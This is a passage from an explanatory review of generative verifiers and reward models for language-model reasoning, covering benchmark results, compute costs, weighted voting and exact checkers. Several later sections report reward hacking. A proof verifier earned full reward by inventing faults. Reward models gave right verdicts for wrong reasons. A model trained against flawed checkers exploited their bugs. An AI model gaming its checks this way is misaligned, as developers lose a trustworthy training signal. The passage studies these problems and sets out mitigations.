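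| MMLU set | One unchecked answer | Discriminative verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

GenRM-CoT beats the discriminative verifier by 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger leads on the harder sets. In abstract algebra, GenRM-CoT gains 15.6 points over a single unchecked answer, and the discriminative verifier alone gains about 12.

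On MATH, GenRM-CoT matched the discriminative verifier's Best-of-32 score with about five solutions per problem, 6.4 times fewer. It needed only 1.5 times fewer on the word puzzles and 1.2 times fewer on GSM8K, according to the conference version of *Generative Verifiers*. These figures leave out the compute needed to write 32 checks for each solution.

The direct verifier, which writes no reasoning, performed about as well as the discriminative one or slightly better. Predicting the word "Yes" instead of a number therefore helps little by itself, as expected given how similar the two losses are. The gain comes with written checks, which add three things at once: reasoning before the verdict, an average over many attempts, and training examples that draw on reference solutions. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because a single written check beat the discriminative verifier on college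 mathematics. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, letting Gemini see reference solutions while it wrote the training checks raised GSM8K accuracy from 87.8% to 91.7%.

The researchers also compared GenRM with LLM-as-a-judge, which means asking an existing model to check solutions without training it to do so. On the mathematics tests, the judge was Gemini 1.0 Pro, which wrote 32 checks per solution. It did worse than the trained Gemma verifiers, even though it was the more capable model and had written their training examples. It had a reference solution when writing those examples, but not when judging.

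GenRM-CoT also beat self-consistency on MATH. The two can be combined by adding the verifier's scores for all solutions that share a final answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. On MATH, this worked better than self-consistency alone, and it needed 2.5 times fewer solutions with GenRM-CoT's scores than with the discriminative verifier's. On GSM8K, it raised the score only from 93.4% to 93.5%.

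### DPO against classification, a second time

Hosseini and colleagues had found that the DPO verifier performed best in V-STaR, but in the GenRM experiments it did worse than even the direct version of GenRM, which only roughly matched the discriminative verifier.

The most likely explanation is that the discriminative verifier was trained better than the one in V-STaR. For this verifier, the researchers tried six learning rates, which control how fast a model learns, and three levels of weight decay and four of dropout, which control how closely it fits its examples. For DPO, they tried four learning rates and five values of β. The discriminative verifier may have had the more thorough search, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

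The GenRM experiments support V-STaR's practice of ranking solutions by their plain probability under the DPO verifier. *Generative Verifiers* reports that this worked better than ranking by DPO's reward.

DPO eroded the V-STaR verifier's ability to solve problems. GenRM's joint loss, by contrast, keeps correct solutions in the training data, so learning to check solutions improves problem solving, and vice versa.

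### What improves the verifier

Adding solutions to the training data improved the verifier on every task, with or without written checks. Learning to solve problems apparently helps a model judge others' solutions. But too much solution data made the verifier worse. On GSM8K, a λ of 1/4 was a good compromise.

Learning to write checks also helped models solve problems. Those trained on both solutions and written checks produced at least one correct solution in N attempts more often than those trained on solutions alone. The improvement was larger on the word puzzles, where a program had written the checks, than on GSM8K, where Gemini's checks may contain errors.

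Accuracy also rose as the researchers increased the number of training checks per solution from one to four. They suspect that seeing several checks of the same solution makes a model less likely to learn the mistakes in any one of them. Raising the number of solutions per problem from 8 to 32 helped as well.

All the verifiers improved with size, from 2 to 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the generative ones outperformed the discriminative ones at every size. That range is narrow, and these are all small models from 2024.

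### Generative reward models since 2025

*Generative Verifiers* ended by suggesting that reinforcement learning could produce more accurate verifiers, and researchers soon tried it. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the usual way to train verifiers has shifted from imitating examples to DPO, and more recently to reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

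Hosseini co-supervised one of the follow-ups, *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning on mathematics already produces many solutions labelled correct or incorrect. The paper's method, RLⱽ, uses these to train the same model as a verifier that directly answers "Yes" or "No", by adding a verification term, weighted by λ, to the reinforcement learning objective. At test time the model scores its own solutions, without a second model.

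With 512 solutions per problem on a 500-problem MATH test, RLⱽ was 4% more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning followed by asking the model to judge its own work. It matched that baseline's accuracy with up to 32 times less computation. The main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the gains held in a 7-billion-parameter version. RLⱽ leaves out the written check, the part of GenRM that had helped most, because a verifier that reasons in text needs separate training data and more computation.

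Other researchers also trained verifiers to write out their checks, but without giving them example checks to learn from. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) started with a model that already wrote long chains of thought and trained it with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They left out problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions. On such problems, a verifier can be rewarded for judging how hard the problem is, without checking the solution for errors.

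Training raised Heimdall's accuracy at judging solutions to the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition, from 62.5% to 94.5%, and a majority vote over 64 checks raised it to 97.5%. Shi and Jin also used the 2024 problems to choose the final version of the model, so the 2025 competition is the fairer test. Its accuracy there with repeated checks was about 96%.

Researchers have also extended the approach to general requests, where there is often no single right answer. *RM-R1* (2025) trains a reward model on examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a model that reasons in text before choosing between two responses. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for judging each request, then criticises each response and scores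 it from 1 to 10. Its overall score across several tests of reward models rose from 67.9 with one sample to 71.0 with 32. Using a second model to filter out poor critiques raised this to 72.8.

Two findings by Liu and colleagues complicate the case for GenRM. They sometimes told the model which response was best while it wrote its training critiques, much as the GenRM researchers had supplied a reference solution. With this hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, and critiques written without the hint seemed more useful for training.

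On tasks with checkable answers, a reward model that outputs only a number scored 66.7%, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 60.4% with 32 samples and 63.2% with the filter. Both started from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that generative reward models perform better on unfamiliar data than discriminative ones. DeepSeek-GRM's results were more even across subjects, but written reasoning didn't make it better at judging correctness. Long checks also take a lot of compute, so *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines them with quick numerical scores.

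### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Reinforcement learning on verdicts, like filtering training checks by verdict, rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, a correctly formatted response earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is an expert's score. The verifier could therefore get the full reward on a flawed proof by inventing faults, as long as its score was right.

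They added a second verifier to check the first one's criticism. It assesses whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score, and they multiplied the first verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The proof scores stayed as accurate as before, so measuring their accuracy alone would have shown no improvement. The second verifier supplied the quality ratings, which makes them weaker evidence than expert ratings would be.

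Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the problem by splitting experts' explanations of why one response was better than another into separate points and counting how many of these a model also gave. In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. One response never names the product and breaks the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the other response, as the expert did, but o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons and o3-mini gave none. The smaller model praised the winning response for its emojis and its label "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

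The paper uses "deceptive alignment" to mean only a right verdict for a wrong reason. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well to hide different goals, but the experiments don't test for any intention to deceive.

The best of the 19 models in the study gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on verdicts alone, its agreement with the experts' reasons declined. They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a right verdict with bad reasons received little reward. Agreement rose from 25% to 37%, and the model beat the version trained on verdicts alone by 3 points on one test of judging and 7 on another.

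## Using a verifier: cost, reinforcement learning and limits

GenRM needed fewer solutions than other methods to reach the same accuracy, but that count excluded the 32 checks it wrote for each solution. A user could instead skip the checks, use the same compute to sample far more solutions, and take the most common answer. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared these two options using equal amounts of compute. Hosseini was a joint first author.

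### The price of a check

The computation a language model uses is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it writes. Suppose it writes S solutions to a problem and V checks of each solution, and a check is λ times as long as a solution. Measured in solutions, the cost is

C = S(1 + λV)

Self-consistency uses no checks, so V = 0 and it takes S units of compute. Singhi and colleagues let their fine-tuned verifiers write up to twice as many tokens as the generator, so they set λ to 2. Four solutions with 32 checks each then take 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260 units, as much as 260 solutions without checks.

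The earlier result reverses when the computing used for checks is counted. On MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B as both generator and verifier, GenRM with 32 checks matched self-consistency with a quarter of the solutions. But it needed 8 times as much computing, and 128 times as much to beat self-consistency's best score by 3.8%. Other models followed the same pattern. In the table, a "prompted" verifier had no special training in checking, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought.

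| Model and verifier | Test | Computing to match self-consistency | Largest gain | Computing for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

GenRM outperforms self-consistency at large computing budgets because self-consistency stops improving at about 128 solutions. If the most common answer is wrong, more votes won't change it, but a verifier can still pick out a rarer correct solution. This probably explains why GenRM helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, its score was up to 30% higher than self-consistency's in relative terms. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled self-consistency's score, using 256 times the computing. Better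 checking also reduced the computing needed, as a fine-tuned verifier reached the same accuracy as a prompted one with up to 16 times less.

The smaller gains are uncertain because Singhi and colleagues used only 128 MATH problems, so a 1.7% gain is about two problems. On 64 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama-3.3-70B gained 2.5%, or fewer than two questions, with 256 times the computing. The finding that self-consistency is better at low budgets is more certain because it held for every model they tried.

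Self-consistency works only when a program can tell whether two answers match. Two correct pieces of code rarely have the same text, so a programmer has to compare their outputs, run tests or use a verifier.

### Dividing the budget

A user who does pay for checks still has to decide how many solutions to write. With too few solutions, none may be correct, and with too few checks, the verifier may overlook the correct one. Singhi and colleagues measured accuracy with up to 128 solutions per problem and 128 checks per solution, found the best split at each budget and fitted a curve to the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best numbers grew as

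S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

If the compute budget grows 100-fold, the number of solutions should therefore grow about 14-fold and the number of checks per solution about 6-fold. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution for all three models. The exact exponents for Qwen and Llama can't hold at every budget, because each pair adds up to more than 1 and the total number of checks, S × V, would eventually exceed what the budget allows.

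### Weighted voting

Weighted voting, which the GenRM researchers also tried, returns the answer whose solutions have the highest total verifier score. In the problem about Beth's cookies, five of the ten solutions gave 3, four gave the correct answer, 6, and one gave 8. Suppose a verifier scores each solution that gave 3 at 0.4, each that gave 6 at 0.7 and the one that gave 8 at 0.95. Self-consistency returns 3 and Best-of-10 returns 8. The weighted totals are 2.0 for 3, 2.8 for 6 and 0.95 for 8, so weighted voting returns 6.

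This makes verifiers that need little computation more useful. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. Scoring 32 solutions took only 2% as much computation as writing them. Heimdall, the verifier Shi and Jin trained with reinforcement learning, used over 50% more computation to write one check of each solution than it took to write the solutions. On AIME 2025, a single answer was right 51.9% of the time. With 32 solutions, Best-of-32 scored 60.8%, self-consistency 66.6% and weighted voting 68.8%.

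With the same compute budget, weighted voting and a similar hybrid method beat Heimdall until the budget was slightly more than the compute needed to write 32 solutions. Heimdall did better at larger budgets. Montgomery and colleagues thus found the same pattern as Singhi and colleagues, who had tested GenRM only with Best-of-k. If Singhi and colleagues had used GenRM's scores for weighted voting, it might have caught up with self-consistency at a smaller budget.

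### One model that solves and judges

RLⱽ, the method in *Putting the Value Back in RL* (published in May 2025 and revised in April 2026), avoids most of the computation of checking a solution because it generates only a one-word verdict. It also makes up for the loss of the learned value function, which recent reinforcement learning methods had dropped.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions and training makes the better ones more likely. An older algorithm, PPO, judges what counts as better with a value function, a second network that predicts the reward from an unfinished solution. For language models this network can be slow and inaccurate, and it takes up a lot of memory. GRPO, a newer algorithm, drops it. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and compares each one's reward, rᵢ, with the rest of the group:

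advantage of solution i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four solutions is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others have about −0.58, so training makes the correct one more likely and the others less likely.

A value function can also act as a verifier at test time, because it estimates how likely a solution is to earn the reward. GRPO leaves the user without one. Sareen and colleagues fill the gap by training the model to judge its own labelled solutions as well. Training maximises

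J = J_RL + λ × J_verify

J_RL is the usual reinforcement learning objective, and J_verify is the negative of the direct GenRM verifier's loss. Here λ is the weight on judging, not the length of a check. Whichever solutions are rarer, correct or incorrect, are repeated in the data so that the model sees equal numbers of both.

For 256 solutions of 1,000 tokens each, the cost formula gives about 256.3 with one-word verdicts and 16,640 with 32 long checks per solution. The formula leaves out the computation needed to read a solution. Reading takes roughly as much computation as writing, although it is much faster because the model processes all the words at once. Even if including it doubles the total for one-word verdicts, that total remains far below the one for written checks.

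Sareen and colleagues report that RLⱽ raised accuracy on MATH by over 20% when the model could write many solutions and choose among them. Most of that gain must come from having many solutions, because RLⱽ was only 4% ahead of a model that judged its own 512 solutions without being trained to judge. RLⱽ used 8 to 32 times less computing than this baseline. Like RLⱽ, the baseline gave one-word verdicts, so the experiment measures the benefit of training a model to judge, not how RLⱽ compares with written checks.

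The benefit also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With GRPO, raising λ increased the model's accuracy at judging from about 50% to 80% but reduced its accuracy at solving problems from about 54% to 35%. The trade-off was milder with leave-one-out PPO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group. With that algorithm, the model solved problems best when λ was near 1, and it also judged well at that setting.

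On AIME 2024, weighted voting beat both self-consistency and Best-of-k once a model with short chains of thought wrote eight or more solutions. The paper's main text reports the same result for a model with long chains of thought, but an appendix names Best-of-k as the best method. With an untrained verifier, Best-of-k did much worse than either kind of voting. Weighted voting is therefore safer with a weak verifier, because Best-of-k works well only if the verifier rarely gives a wrong solution the top score.

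### Leaning too hard on a verifier

Cobbe and colleagues had seen Best-of-k get worse beyond about 400 candidates. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how this happens. Best-of-k succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct solution beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few candidates, the average scores of the two groups matter most, but with many, the extremes do. If incorrect solutions score lower on average but vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. For bell-shaped score distributions, the incorrect solutions catch up at roughly

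n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

candidates, where μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of correct and incorrect solutions and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n* is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, it is about 270,000. A test with a handful of candidates can therefore say little about how a verifier will do with hundreds.

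Search depends on the verifier even more, because the verifier also scores unfinished solutions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested a version in which a generator proposes several next steps, the verifier keeps the most promising, and the process repeats. If the verifier discards every path that could lead to the right answer, the search can't recover. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among those the system finishes.

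Search beat plain sampling when each produced one solution per problem, but with 32 solutions it fell behind by about 5% to 10% on GSM8K and 20% to 30% on MATH. The gap was larger still on the hardest MATH problems when the models had trained only on easier ones. In most failed searches, the generator had produced a usable step at every stage, but the verifier had rejected it. Coverage somewhat overstates how useful plain sampling is, since a user would still need a way to pick the correct solution out of the 32.

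A verifier that intervenes less can do better. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a small trained component that lets a model reject a step and try again, up to a fixed number of times. They trained it to reject the step at which the model's chance of reaching the right answer had clearly dropped. Across five sets of competition problems, Qwen3-14B's average score rose from 54.5% to 64.6% with 1.21 times as many generated tokens. Voting among eight solutions scored 62.4% with about 8 times as many. For gpt-oss-20b, voting was more accurate, at 70.6% against 66.8%, but used nearly six times as many tokens.

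### Checking other models and other subjects

In both Singhi and colleagues' study and RLⱽ, a model checks solutions from itself or from a close copy. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that this is the least useful arrangement for models without special training as verifiers. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured

verifier gain = precision − generator's accuracy

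A verifier's precision is the share of its accepted solutions that are correct. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the incorrect ones, its precision is 82%, a gain of 22 points over the generator's 60%. If it accepts 80% of the incorrect ones, the gain is only 3 points.

Models tended to accept wrong solutions that resembled their own, so gains from verification were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when it checked those of a model from another family. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work as they solve a problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with only 1% to 2% for Llama 3 models. Verification helped most on mathematical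 and logical problems, so results from mathematics may overstate its value elsewhere.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers on about 4,000 questions in four sciences. Each verifier saw the reference answer and only had to judge whether a response matched it, which is much easier than what V-STaR and GenRM do. Accuracy still varied widely by subject. One trained verifier, xVerify-9B-C, was right 96% of the time in chemistry but 83% in mathematics, and another scored 94% in physics and 69% in mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that verifiers transfer poorly between subjects. But they didn't vary the subjects the verifiers were trained on, so some of the difference may come from answers being harder to compare in some subjects than in others.

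Changing the format also affected the results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 92% of the correct mathematics responses when it could write only 8 tokens, but 48% when it could write up to 4,000. Its overall accuracy was about 78% both times, even though there was a large change in which mistakes it made.

Some skill transfers to other subjects. After training on MATH alone, RLⱽ scored over 10% higher than its baseline on physics questions from GPQA, with 512 solutions per question. Part of that lead may come from better solving rather than better verification.

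### Free-form answers and agent tasks

Many questions have answers that a simple program can't check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had a single numerical answer that fixed rules could check. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to compare a response's final step with an expert-written reference answer, and used its verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning.

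With 100,000 training questions, the model that learned from these verdicts scored 65.0% in mathematics and 35.0% across subjects. With rewards from fixed rules, the scores were 51.7% and 16.9%, and both had fallen as the researchers added data. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both supplied the labels for training the reward model and graded the final answers, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model marks as correct. Its judgments agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes a large distortion less likely. The method also needs reference answers, so it can supply rewards in training but can't check answers to new questions.

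A verifier for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, has to judge a whole record of actions. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare two attempts at a time and score each on a 20-level scale. They averaged all 20 levels, weighted by the model's probability for each, instead of taking the most likely score. On one database task, an ordinary judge with a five-level scale gave a good and a bad attempt the same score in 88 of 100 trials. The averaged 20-level scores favoured the good attempt in 77 trials and the bad one in 23.

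The next table shows their results on two coding tests. The last column gives the score of a perfect verifier, which would find a successful attempt whenever there was one.

| Test | One attempt | Chosen by the verifier | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier achieved 38% of the possible improvement on the first test and 25% on the second. On SWE-Bench Verified, the attempts came from three models, and always using the best one, Claude Opus 4.5, would have scored 76.8%, only 1.4 points less than the verifier. The verifier also required a lot of computation, with 24 evaluations per comparison (eight repetitions on each of three criteria). Kwok and colleagues did not train their verifier, so a trained one might do better.

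### Exact checkers

A learned verifier estimates whether a solution is correct, while an exact checker applies fixed rules. Program tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules of logic, and it now confirms proofs written by AI. If a generator succeeds with probability p on each attempt, an exact checker finds a correct solution among n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 96% for p = 0.05 and n = 64. This probability never falls as attempts are added, whereas the accuracy of Best-of-k with a learned verifier can.

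Exact checkers can also supply rewards for training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites researchers who rewarded a model for counterexamples that Lean had verified. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turned written policies into programs that check both a model's decision and the reasons it cites. The researchers then built seven faulty versions of this checker and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each, while the exact version also scored every attempt. Compared with training on the exact reward, one overly generous checker lowered the true reward in every repetition, and a second did more harm. The model adapts to the checker's mistakes during training, so a fault that rarely matters in a test can come up often.

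A checker is exact only about what it checks. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended claim. Checkers also have bugs. In small controlled experiments, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and software commands let wrong outputs through, and that simple search methods could find and exploit the bugs. The paper recommends that, before training, developers fuzz a checker by running it on many generated inputs to find wrong ones that it accepts.
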